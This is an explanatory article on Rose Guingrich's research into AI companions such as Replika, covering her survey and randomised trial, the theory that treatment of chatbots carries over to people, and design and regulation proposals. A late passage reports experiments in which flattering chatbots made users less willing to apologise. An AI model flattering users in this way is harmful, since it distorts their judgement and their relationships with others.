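# Rose Guingrich's recommendations for designing and governing AI companions

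## Who Rose Guingrich is and what the research found

Rose E. Guingrich is a researcher in psychology and social policy at Princeton University who studies how people come to see chatbots as having minds, and how that affects the way people treat one another. Much of her work concerns AI companions, which are chatbots built or used for friendship, mentorship, romance or emotional support. These include apps made for the purpose, such as Replika, and general assistants such as ChatGPT when people use them for company. Guingrich's advice to developers and policymakers draws on two studies of Replika that she ran with the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano: a survey in early 2023 and a randomised trial that they reported in 2025.

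Guingrich came to the subject before ChatGPT existed. As a psychology undergraduate, she also took courses on how different cultures understand the self and the person, and in 2019 she took one on transhumanism and artificial intelligence. In All Tech Is Human's interview *Meet our Princeton University Graduate Fellows*, she recalls sensing that AI would develop too quickly for policy to keep up, and choosing her doctoral topic to help narrow that gap. When she started her PhD, no other student in her department studied the psychology of human-AI interaction.

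All Tech Is Human, an organisation for people who work on responsible technology, made Guingrich a fellow in 2025. There she led the work on its *AI Companions and Chatbots mini guide* and moderated a panel with speakers from OpenAI, the Young People's Alliance and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The guide is the organisation's document, so it doesn't necessarily represent Guingrich's own views. According to her biography in *AI Companions*, a podcast episode from the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines (PRISM), she also founded Ethicom, a consultancy that offers tools and information for responsible AI use and development, and hosts the podcast *Our Lives with Bots* with Angy Watson.

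Rose Guingrich was a PhD candidate at Princeton University in October 2025, according to the university's notice for a talk she gave that month, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). The author list of *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) places her at both Princeton and Ethicom in January 2026. She wrote that paper with Dvija Mehta and Umang Bhatt, and it goes beyond companions to cover what happens when people let a chatbot form their beliefs for them.

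### What the two studies measure

Anthropomorphism means ascribing human traits, including mental states, to something that is not human. Mind attribution is the part that concerns consciousness, feeling and the capacity to act. Psychologists commonly split it into experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain or love, and agency, the capacity to plan, remember and exercise self-control. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) measured consciousness separately by asking people how far they agreed that Replika was conscious of itself, of them and of the world around it. They also measured general human-likeness with sliders between opposites such as "machinelike" and "humanlike", or "dead" and "alive". Each participant's anthropomorphism score was the average of all 22 items.

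These scores record users' judgements. Neither study compared a more humanlike version of Replika with a less humanlike one, so differences in the scores reflect the users and their conversations with the app.

### The 2023 survey

For *Chatbots as Social Companions* (2023), Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 regular Replika users in January and February 2023, recruited through the app's Reddit forum. They also used the research platform Prolific to recruit a comparison group of 135 non-users in the US and UK. The users answered questions about their relationship with the chatbot. The non-users read a description of Replika, looked at pictures of its interface and answered questions about a relationship they imagined having with it. Ratings ran from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and higher numbers more favourable.

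| Question | Replika users (mean) | Non-users (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm or help to social interactions | 5.16 | 3.86 |
| Harm or help to relationships with family and friends | 4.84 | 3.80 |
| Harm or help to self-esteem | 5.57 | 4.15 |
| How they would feel if the chatbot really had emotions | 5.46 | 3.05 |
| How good or bad it would be if it became a living being | 5.69 | 2.78 |
| How good or bad it would be to depend on it a lot | 3.91 | 2.29 |

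Users thought their chatbot had helped them, most of all with self-esteem, and almost none reported harm. They reported a milder benefit to their human relationships than the averages may suggest, and their most common answer about both social interactions and family and friends was "neutral". Non-users were less positive on every question. Guingrich and Graziano write in the abstract that non-users viewed relationships with chatbots as harmful, which is a stronger claim than the ratings support. Two of non-users' three average ratings were no more than a fifth of a point below neutral, and the one for self-esteem was slightly above it.

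The users' average response fell below neutral on only one question, which was about dependence. They would have welcomed a Replika with real emotions, or even a living one, but were lukewarm about relying on it heavily. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that users may be aware of the limits of these relationships.

Users' written answers were even more positive, with 82% describing only positive effects and 5% only negative ones. One woman with complex post-traumatic stress disorder said Replika had made her a better communicator and given her somewhere safe to experience trust. Another user wrote that the chatbot was a reminder of what human contact is like, which sometimes brought on real sadness. Non-users were more evenly divided, with 30.5% writing only negative comments and 25% only positive ones.

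The survey's main result for Guingrich's later work is that users who saw chatbots as more humanlike tended to report more social benefit. This is the reverse of what one might expect if humanlike chatbots unsettled people, either by intruding on human roles or because of the "uncanny valley", the unease that many people feel at something almost but not quite human. Guingrich and Graziano found a correlation of r = 0.52 between perceived human-likeness and reported social benefit (the average of the three harm-or-help ratings), where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. That corresponds to about a quarter of the variation in reported benefit. The correlations for mind attribution were lower, at 0.44 for consciousness, 0.43 for experience and 0.32 for agency.

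When Guingrich and Graziano put all four measures into one statistical model, removing human-likeness cut the explained share of the variation in reported benefit from 26% to 17%. Removing consciousness, experience or agency made practically no difference. So in this sample, people's belief that Replika was conscious added little to the prediction of reported benefit once their general impression of its human-likeness was taken into account. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the human-likeness ratings may capture more of a single underlying perception, or that people may find human-likeness easier to rate than a hidden property such as consciousness.

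The correlation was nearly the same among non-users (r = 0.50), who had no relationship with Replika, so a chatbot's effect on their social lives can't explain it. A general fondness for the technology would be enough to explain it, since someone who likes the idea of a companion chatbot will probably rate it as both more lifelike and more helpful. The same disposition may account for part of the correlation among users. Guingrich and Graziano raise the possibility that people differ in how readily they see a mind in a machine, and that those with unmet social needs see something human because they need to.

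They also acknowledge the survey's limits. The users selected themselves, and recruiting from a forum of current enthusiasts was likely to miss people who had left because Replika bored or hurt them. Users reported their own social health (the state of their relationships, sense of belonging and social life), so they could sincerely credit the chatbot with improvements that friends and family never noticed. And because they answered only one questionnaire, at one point in time, nobody can tell whether seeing Replika as human brought the benefits, the benefits made Replika seem more human, or something else caused both. In the paper, they announced a longitudinal trial with a control group to investigate these questions.

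### The 2025 trial

For the trial, Guingrich and Graziano recruited 183 adults through Prolific and randomly assigned them to do one of two tasks for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. One group chatted by text with Replika about anything they liked. The other played the *New York Times* word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword, which also involve sitting alone and typing words into an app. Participants filled in surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, and Guingrich interviewed them at the start and the end. They uploaded time-stamped screenshots to prove they had done the task, and earned $110 plus bonuses for regular participation. In total, 155 people finished, 78 in the Replika group and 77 in the games group. On average, they did their task more than six days a week.

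The trial's strength is its comparison with word games. In a larger four-week study of 981 people using ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues found that heavier use was associated with slightly more loneliness and less socialising. But everyone in that study used the chatbot, so, as Guingrich and Graziano point out, changes over the four weeks could have reflected trends in the wider population. Guingrich and Graziano also preregistered their hypotheses and analyses, putting them on public record in advance. The trial appears to take up only one page of the conference proceedings, judging from the reference list of *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026), so readers need the preprint for the methods and statistics.

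Three weeks with Replika made no significant difference to social health or loneliness compared with three weeks of word games. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much they thought their task had affected their social interactions and relationships. The Replika group did have a stronger desire to socially connect for a while, which the trial measured separately from loneliness by asking whether people wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Replika group averaged 1.95 on day 7 against 1.46 for the games group, and 1.94 against 1.49 on day 14. By day 21 there was no significant difference.

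Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a rise in the desire to connect with other people, but the questions do not specify people, so a participant who wanted "someone to talk to" could have meant Replika. Even on the days when the groups differed, the Replika group's average was only about the level labelled "a little".

They had also made seven specific predictions. In the table, ρ is a rank correlation, which one reads much like r.

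| Prediction | Result | Borne out? |
|---|---|---|
| People who are lonelier at the start anthropomorphise Replika more | No link (ρ = 0.03) | No |
| People with a higher desire to socially connect at the start anthropomorphise it more | ρ = 0.40 | Yes |
| People who anthropomorphise it more report a greater social impact | ρ = 0.52 | Yes |
| People who anthropomorphise it more show greater changes in social health | No significant link | No |
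| Anthropomorphism mediates between the desire to connect and social impact | Indirect effect of 0.16 out of a total of 0.29 | Yes |
| Vulnerable people report a greater social impact | No significant difference between 31 vulnerable and 47 other participants | No |
| Replika is no more habit-forming than word games | Four weeks later, 22% had gone on using Replika and 62% had gone on playing the games | Yes |

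The split between loneliness and the desire to connect conflicts with some earlier experiments, in which lonelier people did anthropomorphise machines more. Guingrich and Graziano explain the split by motivation. A chronically lonely person may have grown wary of others and stopped reaching out, whereas a person who wants company right now has both the need and the drive to engage. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result, and the trial did not test it.

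The null result on vulnerability depends on how the researchers defined vulnerability. A clustering algorithm sorted the 78 people in the Replika group by mental health conditions, loneliness, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism, and the more vulnerable cluster had 31 people. A comparison of 31 people with 47 can easily miss a moderate difference and would almost certainly miss a rare but severe one. All the participants were adults and were paid, and the researchers told them not to share anything sensitive or identifying with Replika. Those instructions protected them but probably also limited the confiding that people often seek from a companion.

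Of the 65 people in each group who answered the follow-up survey, 14 had continued using Replika and 40 had continued playing the games. This is good evidence that most people assigned to use Replika do not get hooked on it. It is weaker evidence about people who download a companion app because they want one. Continued use is also only a rough measure of attachment. Six of the 14 were still using Replika at the follow-up, but the figures do not show whether any of them had come to depend on it.

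The test of changes in social health has a different weakness. The prediction was about change, but Guingrich and Graziano's reported analysis correlates people's anthropomorphism scores with the level of their social health during the trial. Someone whose social health improved from very poor to middling would not stand out in this analysis. Finding no link is therefore weaker evidence against an effect than it seems.

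### How far the mediation result goes

A mediation analysis estimates how much of the association between two things operates through a third. Guingrich and Graziano present theirs as the trial's central finding because it suggests a mechanism in which the desire to connect leads people to anthropomorphise the chatbot, which then has more influence on how they interact with other people.

In the Replika group, a one-unit higher desire to connect on day 1 was associated with 0.54 more anthropomorphism. A one-unit higher anthropomorphism score was associated with 0.30 more reported social impact, holding the desire to connect constant. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, 0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16. The direct effect, meaning any link between the desire to connect and social impact that doesn't run through anthropomorphism, was 0.13 and not statistically significant. The two effects add up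 to a total of 0.29, about 57% of which Guingrich and Graziano attribute to anthropomorphism. That percentage is imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect runs from 0.03 to 0.33. The data are therefore compatible with a negligible indirect effect and with one as large as the total.

The bigger problem for causal inference is that participants were randomly assigned to chat with Replika, but not to anthropomorphise it. The mediation analysis compares people within the Replika group, so its evidence is as correlational as the survey's. People who see a chatbot as humanlike may differ from the rest in many other ways. In an exploratory analysis in the same paper, participants who started with more favourable attitudes to AI, or a stronger belief that AI has agency, went on to anthropomorphise Replika more. The mediation model does not adjust for those prior views.

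The study measured the desire to connect on day 1, but participants rated Replika's human-likeness and its social impact in the same surveys, so timing doesn't help establish the second step either. Someone could well have started to see Replika as more human because they found the conversations useful.

Some people in the word-game group also anthropomorphised the games, attributing mental states to them, perhaps as if to an opponent. In that group the path from anthropomorphism to reported social impact was 0.31, practically the same as for Replika. Seeing a mind in a word game seems unlikely to change how a person gets on with their family. A simpler explanation is that some people give emphatic answers to any question about a task they have been doing for weeks. If so, part of the Replika result may have the same source. The groups did seem to differ at an earlier step, because the desire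 to connect did not predict who would anthropomorphise a word game. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that the mediating role of anthropomorphism is specific to the chatbot. However, they do not report a direct test of whether the two groups differ, and a significant result in one group with a non-significant result in the other does not establish a difference.

"Impact" is also easy to misread, because the measure in the mediation analysis ignores direction. Guingrich and Graziano took each person's harm-or-help ratings and counted only the distance from neutral, so a participant who called Replika moderately harmful received the same score as one who called it moderately helpful. In the abstract, they report that anthropomorphism was associated with greater impact, add that the desire to connect is rising in the wider world, and conclude that "this finding may be cause for concern". Someone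 who reads only the abstract could easily assume that the impact was bad.

Participants thought Replika's effect on their social lives was mostly good. When Guingrich and Graziano took into account whether participants rated the effects as positive or negative, people who anthropomorphised Replika more reported more positive effects on their social interactions and relationships. The correlation rose from 0.61 on day 7 to 0.71 on day 21. These are the trial's strongest correlations between anthropomorphism and social outcomes, but the abstract does not mention them. Anthropomorphism had no link with scores on a separate 18-item social health scale, which covers friendships, belonging and support without referring to the chatbot. Neither result supports the concern in the abstract, which seems to come from the theory that Guingrich and Graziano brought to the trial. According to that theory,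 people who see a mind in a chatbot practise ways of behaving with it and then carry them over to other people.

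## Why it matters that users see a mind in a chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano had set out that theory a year before the trial. Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, argue that whether AI is conscious matters less than the fact that people can see it as conscious, because how they treat it may change how they treat one another. Their subject is what they call social actor AI, which includes voice assistants and social robots as well as chatbots, so much of their evidence comes from machines that nobody would call companions. The argument runs as follows:

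1. People ascribe a humanlike mind, including consciousness, to AI that looks, talks or behaves like a person.
2. When they do, they use the same mental models, or "schemas", that they use to understand other people.
3. Because the models are the same, behaviour that people practise on the AI carries over to humans.
4. Society therefore has a reason to care how people treat AI, and what treatment its design invites, even if the AI feels nothing.

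### From seeing a mind to treating it like a person

There is good evidence that people ascribe minds to machines, sometimes despite what they know about them. In one experiment that Guingrich and Graziano cite, 134 German-speaking participants saw either a text chatbot or a humanoid robot with a woman's face, and read that its software was either simple or complex. They ascribed more mind to the robot whichever description they read. In another, Banks (2019) showed each of 469 people one of four agents called Ray, three AIs and one human. People explained the humanlike AIs' behaviour in terms of mental states, but this did not correlate with whether they said outright that Ray had a mind.

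A user who insists that a chatbot is only a program may still respond to it as if it were a person. This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test. In Guingrich's own Replika studies, users directly rated how conscious the chatbot was. If their unspoken responses are what matter, those ratings could miss them.

The claim about shared mental models has weaker support. People know what their own consciousness is like and assume that other people's is similar. Guingrich and Graziano propose that people automatically assume the same of sufficiently humanlike AI.

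*Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI* (Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this. Forty people had their brain activity recorded as they received random personal feedback, which they believed came from another person, from ChatGPT or from "AICA-2", a supposedly conscious AI. An early response linked to attention, about 200 milliseconds after the feedback, was larger for AICA-2 than for ChatGPT and didn't differ significantly from the response to a human. A later response, linked to evaluating what the feedback means, was larger for the human than for either AI. Believing that an AI is conscious may therefore make people attend to it more as they would to a person, while still giving its opinion less weight than a person's. However, the early difference appeared only on the left side of the head, and participants rated AICA-2 as only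 slightly more conscious than ChatGPT.

People also apply some social habits to machines without needing to believe the machines are conscious. In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, participants estimated numbers of dots and then divided resources. They favoured partners who had agreed with them, and did so about equally for AI and human partners.

An older video-game experiment by Velez and colleagues fits the theory less well. In it, 184 people played with a partner they believed was either a human or a computer, then played a game for money with a stranger. Those who'd had a helpful "human" partner treated the stranger better, but those who'd had a helpful computer partner expected less of the stranger and gave less. Guingrich and Graziano reply that a computer-controlled player of that kind probably didn't activate people's model of a human mind, whereas modern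 AI might. That may be right, but it would let them explain away any failure of carry-over by saying the machine wasn't humanlike enough. A fairer test would measure how much mind each participant saw in the machine and check whether carry-over increased with it.

### Relief or practice

How people treat an AI could carry over to how they treat other people in two opposite ways. Doing something to an AI could serve as relief, making a person less likely to do it to people, or as practice, making them more likely to. Guingrich and Graziano illustrate both with a person who takes out their anger on a chatbot.

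In the relief version, the chatbot is sophisticated enough to react to the user's anger, which makes berating it satisfying. The user comes to rely on these rants, feels better after them and lashes out less at other people.

How a user treats a chatbot can become practice for how they treat people. A user who insults a chatbot and gets only positive or neutral replies faces no consequences, so they keep doing it. Because the chatbot seems human, the user doesn't distinguish sharply between it and other people, and over time begins to lash out at them too. Practice can also be benign, as when someone who has felt safe confiding in a chatbot goes on to confide in a friend.

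In this example, practice means both repeating the abuse and facing no penalty for it. A friend would object or leave, whereas the chatbot stays and remains pleasant. The distinction matters because a designer can change how a chatbot responds to abuse much more easily than how often people get angry.

Guingrich and Graziano think the evidence favours practice, and they rely largely on studies of children. Garg and Sengupta followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks, interviewing them and analysing recordings. They found that the aggressive tone of children's loud commands often carried over into conversations with friends and family. One parent said their son would start shouting if they didn't listen, because Google responded to that tone and he thought his parent would too.

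This is reasonable evidence that the way people speak to machines can carry over to the way they speak to other people. But every family had a device, so the study couldn't compare these children with children who grew up without one. The parent's explanation is also less about consciousness than about the boy having learned that shouting gets results. Children aged five to seven in the same study did believe the device had feelings and thoughts, but Guingrich and Graziano cite no analysis of whether those children were the ones who shouted at their parents.

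They also cite a study in which Replika users' language grew more like their chatbot's over time. The study shows people adapting to the chatbot, but it doesn't show them carrying that change into their interactions with other people.

Their other evidence comes from research on catharsis, the idea that people get rid of anger by expressing it. The designer Luria has proposed "cathartic objects" that react when people attack them, such as a cushion that shakes harder with each sharp tool stuck into it and a humanlike robot bust that responds to thrown knives. The research gives little reason to expect these objects to help, because venting generally fails to reduce aggression and sometimes increases it. In one study, writing to the person who had caused the anger worked better than writing about the feeling, but neither got rid of the anger.

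This is a good argument against the idea that venting brings relief, but it gives weaker support to the rest of the theory. If venting on a pillow doesn't calm people, venting on a chatbot could fail for the same reason, whether or not they see a mind in it. Guingrich and Graziano also go beyond the evidence when they write that bullying a chatbot "would only result in increased aggression toward other people." Their more careful conclusion is that practice effects sometimes occur and that encouraging people, especially children, to mistreat AI is ill-advised.

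### What experiments with adults have found

*How Human is AI?* (2026) most directly tests whether the way people treat a chatbot carries over to how they treat other people. Participants first interacted with ChatGPT, some blaming it for poor performance and others encouraging it to feel proud. They then wrote an email to a subordinate who had admitted skipping a required test before a product launch. Raters scored the emails from those who had blamed ChatGPT as more hostile (2.08 on average, against 1.21) and more disappointed (2.78 against 1.61).

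People who had just scolded a chatbot were harsher than those who had praised it, the opposite of what would be expected if scolding brought relief. But this comparison can't show whether scolding made people harsher or praising made them kinder. It also can't separate the effect of practice from that of mood, since someone who has spent a few minutes complaining may still be irritable when the next email arrives.

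Outside the laboratory, it's hard to tell whether abusing machines changes people or unpleasant people are just more likely to do it. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, find little evidence that people carry their abuse of voice assistants into the rest of their lives. They cite Strait and colleagues, who found that people who were abusive towards robots also posted more abusive tweets in general, and attributed this to existing antisocial tendencies. Other researchers found that users insulted a chatbot far more often and more aggressively than people insult one another, apparently because they knew their words were harmless. These findings weaken the case that abusing chatbots is practice for abusing people, at least among adults, but they don't rule out a small effect. Companies don't release users' conversations, so nobody outside them knows how common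 such abuse is.

Several experiments that used random assignment to control for pre-existing differences found carry-over. Their results suggest that carry-over can happen in ways Guingrich and Graziano's theory doesn't predict.

In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (2024), Tey, Mazar and colleagues had people spend two and a half minutes writing a funny caption with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, but half the participants thought it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI were more demanding and less warm, though no less polite. They then gave lower ratings to a caption by someone called Taylor. The effect was small, at 0.21 to 0.24 standard deviations, and the researchers measured it immediately, so it may not last.

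People were demanding with an AI and then hard on a person, which looks like practice, but they were harsher because they believed their partner was a machine. On Guingrich and Graziano's account, carry-over should be strongest when people see the AI as humanlike, yet here the people who thought they were dealing with a human judged Taylor more kindly.

In a much larger pair of experiments, reported in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) separated two effects. They had 4,171 people play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Participants played ten rounds with a pre-programmed partner, which they believed was either a bot or a human, and then ten with a real person.

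The first effect was carry-over from one partner to the next. People whose first partner had cooperated, or had copied their previous move, cooperated more with the next person, while those whose partner had always cheated came to cooperate less. In the second experiment, the benefit of a good partner had faded by about halfway through the new game, but the harm from a bad one lasted. Harrell and Traeger found no significant difference in carry-over between bots and supposed humans, even though the bot was simple, had no face or voice and did not converse. They also controlled for how participants had played in the first game, which suggests people were learning what to expect of others more than repeating their own habits.

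The second effect was that playing with a bot made people less cooperative afterwards, however the bot had behaved. The odds of cooperating with the next person were 52% lower in the first experiment and 26% lower in the second. The 26% figure is more trustworthy, because in the first experiment people who had played with a bot were more likely to suspect that their human partner was fake. Harrell and Traeger trace part of the effect to empathy. People felt less of it for a bot, and those who felt less later cooperated less with a human, so the harm here seems to come from seeing the bot as too little like a person.

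In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) found that seeing too much mind in a machine can cause harm. They showed 195 people a video of the same robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance ascribed more mind to it and were then more willing to support poor conditions for workers, such as meal-replacement shakes instead of lunch and tiny capsule bedrooms. Guingrich and Graziano cite this work in the trial paper as evidence of carry-over, but it describes a different process.

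In a later experiment, 280 people read that AI was either good or bad at understanding emotions, then placed AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human). Those who read that AI was good at it gave AI a higher average score than the other group did (41 compared with 27) and the average person a lower one (78 compared with 83). After reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, 65% of them chose an Amazon gift card over one from Costco, compared with 52% of the other group. Kim and McGill call this assimilation, meaning that when people think of AI and humans as more alike, their view of humans moves towards their lower view of machines. The effect reversed when the researchers described the robot as having superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision.

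These results support Guingrich and Graziano's broad claim that seeing a mind in AI can affect how people treat each other. They don't support the idea that mistreating an AI is practice for mistreating people, because no participant mistreated an AI or even talked to one. If assimilation is real, someone who is always kind to a chatbot could still come to think less of people, and teaching users to be polite to it wouldn't prevent this.

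Flattery from a chatbot can also change how people treat each other. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two types of experiment with more than 2,400 people, who either read a chatbot's verdict on a personal conflict or discussed one of their own with it. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports that people who had dealt with a flattering chatbot were less likely to apologise or try to make amends. As in the angry-user example, bad behaviour meets no resistance, but here the effect comes from how the chatbot treats users, so it can happen even if they are never rude to it.

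The experiments provide stronger evidence that carry-over happens than that practice causes it. They also measured effects within minutes or hours of a single session, mostly in games and work tasks. The 2025 Replika trial ran longer but relied on users' own reports rather than observations of how they behaved towards anyone.

### What Guingrich and Graziano would regulate

Guingrich and Graziano consider two main options. One is to regulate how people treat AI, either to keep the public from practising cruelty or on the grounds that AI deserves rights. They call this "a non-starter," arguing that no legislature would let the police arrest someone for abusing a chatbot and that proposing it would end a politician's career.

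Guingrich and Graziano prefer to regulate AI so that it discourages antisocial behaviour and encourages prosocial behaviour. A chatbot could ignore abuse, for instance, as people advise children to ignore a bully. Apple's assistant Siri once answered a sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could"; it now replies, "I will not respond to that." They welcome such changes but point out that these depend entirely on companies' goodwill.

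They therefore suggest an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration and advised by psychologists. It would study how to build AI that reinforces prosocial behaviour, and test products on sample groups for short- and long-term psychological effects. Before a wide release, a company might have to show at least that its product does no psychological harm.

They also discuss proposals to limit the technology, including Bryson's argument that developers should keep robots simple enough for people to see them only as property, and a call to ban the development of AI that could be considered sentient. They consider these proposals outdated because AI keeps advancing anyway. In this paper, at least, they are more interested in how AI affects its users than in how humanlike it becomes. They also stress the potential benefits, since a chatbot doesn't tire of working through a conflict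 and could give isolated people a way to practise social skills.

Testing is the strongest of these proposals because it would be useful even if practice is the wrong explanation. A trial that measured how people treated others after using a chatbot could detect harm from lost empathy, assimilation or flattery just as well. Programming a chatbot to respond to abuse is riskier. Lima and Morisseau warn that people may see scolding from a chatbot as an attempt to control them, and do more of what they were scolded for. Their warning applies more to lectures, such as an Alexa feature in Italy that explains to abusive users why their words are sexist, than to the silence that Guingrich and Graziano suggest. Neither paper tests which response works best.

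### Where this leaves the moral status of AI

Guingrich and Graziano write that they "do not take sides" on whether AI is conscious, but they say that moral protection for AI is worth considering because people may harm themselves socially and emotionally by practising cruelty on something humanlike. Graziano treats consciousness as something people attribute to themselves and others, and PRISM notes that Guingrich connects her focus on perception to that theory. The case for regulation doesn't depend on the theory, and someone certain that chatbots feel nothing could accept every step of the argument.

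Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about animals. He thought that people owe duties directly only to rational beings, but that cruelty to animals is still wrong because it hardens a person towards other humans. Unlike Kant, who denied animals direct moral standing, Guingrich and Graziano leave AI's open. Both arguments are vulnerable because they depend on a fact about psychology. If abusing chatbots made people gentler with one another, Guingrich and Graziano's argument would favour abuse. The philosopher Shannon Vallor avoids some of this difficulty by asking what kind of character an activity cultivates. According to BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, she thinks people would do better to practise kindness with robots, as part of living out traits they admire.

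On 8 October 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, as Business Standard reported that month. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Like Guingrich and Graziano, it is prepared to act without settling that question, but uncertainty about a model's status is a reason to protect the model, whereas their concern is for people. The ban regulates users directly, but their objection about criminal law doesn't apply because it is a company's rule. The ban also exempts ordinary frustration. Guingrich and Graziano worry that even subtle effects could shift social norms when so many people use AI, so on their argument everyday rudeness could matter more than rare extremes.

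Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, believes that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. In December 2026, TechSpot reported that he had called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models told in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control. Guingrich and Graziano don't share his certainty about consciousness, but their preferred option is compatible with his warning, because a developer can make a chatbot ignore insults without teaching it that it has interests to defend.

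*The illusion of AI consciousness*, written by neuroscientists for The Transmitter, agrees with Suleyman that there is no evidence of experience in today's AI, and with Guingrich that the danger lies in how people see it. It favours correcting the impression over working around it. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) draws similar advice from Kim and McGill's experiments, that companies should emphasise how AI differs from humans and remind customers when they are dealing with a real person. This advice could conflict with Guingrich and Graziano's approach, because some users may think a chatbot that refuses to put up with insults has feelings that can be hurt.

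## How humanlike a companion chatbot should be

Developers control a chatbot's designed human-likeness, meaning the features they build in, such as a name, face, voice, memory or talk of feelings. Some of these features are easy to overlook. Maeda (2024) describes how personal pronouns, affirmations and the conventions of ordinary conversation help present a chatbot as a companion or assistant. Developers can't decide perceived human-likeness, which is each user's own judgement, and people can judge the same product very differently.

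In both of Guingrich's main studies, participants judged only one chatbot, Replika. In the survey, regular users rated its human-likeness at 4.33 out of 7 on average, while non-users who had only read about it and seen pictures rated it at 2.99. In the trial, Guingrich and Graziano found that participants' desire to socially connect and attitudes to AI on day 1, before they had chatted with Replika, accounted for about 35% of the variation in how much they anthropomorphised it.

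### Why the correlation doesn't settle the design

Survey participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported more social benefit, but this doesn't show that making Replika more humanlike would do more good. One user might rate the app 6 for human-likeness and think it has improved her friendships, while another user of the same app rates it 3 and has noticed no change. Since the app is the same, the difference would come from their attitudes, their needs and the conversations they have had.

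A more realistic face would change the app for both users. If the first user's enthusiasm for technology explains both of her answers, the new face might raise her rating without helping her friendships. It might also put the second user off. The correlation is an equally weak argument for a plainer app, because the first user might lose something she values or might still see the app as a person.

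Even if seeing a chatbot as human did bring benefits, a developer would still have to guess which feature to change. A chatbot could seem more human by remembering the name of a user's sister or by sending the user the message "I miss you." But Guingrich said in a radio interview, Science Friday's *What Does It Mean To Have A Chatbot Companion?* (2025), that some of her participants felt bad about leaving the chatbot after it said it missed them.

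Replika also varies between users. They choose an avatar and can pay to adjust its personality, and Guingrich told Science Friday that conversations in her trial varied widely and that some people never received a romantic advance. Because these differences depended partly on what users chose and typed, comparing users can't replace an experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions.

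### What Guingrich advises

In the survey paper, Guingrich and Graziano don't recommend a particular level of human-likeness. They suggest it may be best for a chatbot to encourage users to engage with real people once it has met a certain threshold of their social need. They think the effects depend on who is using the chatbot, how they use it and what other relationships they have. Someone with few healthy relationships may have little to lose from a companion, and could use it to practise for better relationships.

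Guingrich made a similar argument on the radio. She said companions make many people less lonely in the short term, but if this relief doesn't lead them to other people, the chatbot will replace human contact. When a listener described using ChatGPT as a father figure, Guingrich asked what the listener would turn to without it, and whether that would be any healthier.

Guingrich and Graziano also raise the problem of gender stereotypes, citing Digi.AI, whose avatars have stereotypically feminine features and mannerisms. They think such companions deserve attention from regulators but perhaps not a ban, because they may reinforce negative stereotypes of women for some users while helping others who have been through traumatic relationships. Because users also customise their companions, a less stereotyped default avatar would solve only part of the problem.

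PRISM lists a "proposed design framework for companion chatbots" among the topics Guingrich discusses in its podcast episode, but its summary doesn't give the steps. The summary includes her prediction that people will attribute consciousness to AI more often once humanoid robots become common. This fits the earlier experiment in which people attributed more mind to a robot with a woman's face than to a text chatbot. If she is right, giving an existing chatbot a humanlike body could change how people see it even if its words stayed the same.

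### A lonely user who talks to a companion every night

A woman who has moved to a new city and knows nobody there might talk to a companion for an hour every night. Under Guingrich and Graziano's advice, the chatbot would keep her company at first, then encourage her to see people once she felt less in need. It might ask about a colleague who had suggested lunch, help her write a reply and, a few days later, ask how the lunch went. If this worked, she would gradually have less reason to open the app.

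The chatbot would need to detect when a user had reached the threshold, which Guingrich and Graziano don't define. Hours of use wouldn't be enough to show this, because a sociable person might chat for just as long for fun. There is also no obvious point at which fondness becomes a disorder. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, and instead suggested a wide spectrum of involvement.

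The chatbot could ask her how she feels, but it would have to ask about her desire to socially connect rather than her loneliness, because only the desire predicted anthropomorphism in Guingrich's trial. If that desire falls, she may be content, or she may have given up on people, as Guingrich and Graziano think chronically lonely people sometimes do. A chatbot that couldn't tell the difference might suggest a party to someone who had stopped reaching out. Waiting for a threshold would also mean that a user whose needs the chatbot never meets would never get the encouragement.

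It would also matter whether she had anyone safe to turn to. Guingrich pointed out on the radio that some people seek AI companions because their family or friends don't have their best interests at heart. Even well-meant prompts can upset people. In an interview with MSUToday (2026), the researcher Campos-Castillo discusses the need to find ways to limit dependency on chatbots without causing distress.

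A simpler rule would be to give the encouragement at intervals. All Tech Is Human's *Community Reflections and Multistakeholder Recommendations* proposes that companions periodically encourage human connection, professional support or community involvement where appropriate, and offer resources such as local event calendars. Guingrich was one of its 30 contributing authors and reviewers, but not a lead author. Periodic prompts wouldn't need a precise threshold, although they would reach some people at the wrong moment. The organisation also wants chatbots to respond with more restraint when a user shows signs of grief, crisis or obsessive use, which again raises the problem of detecting those signs.

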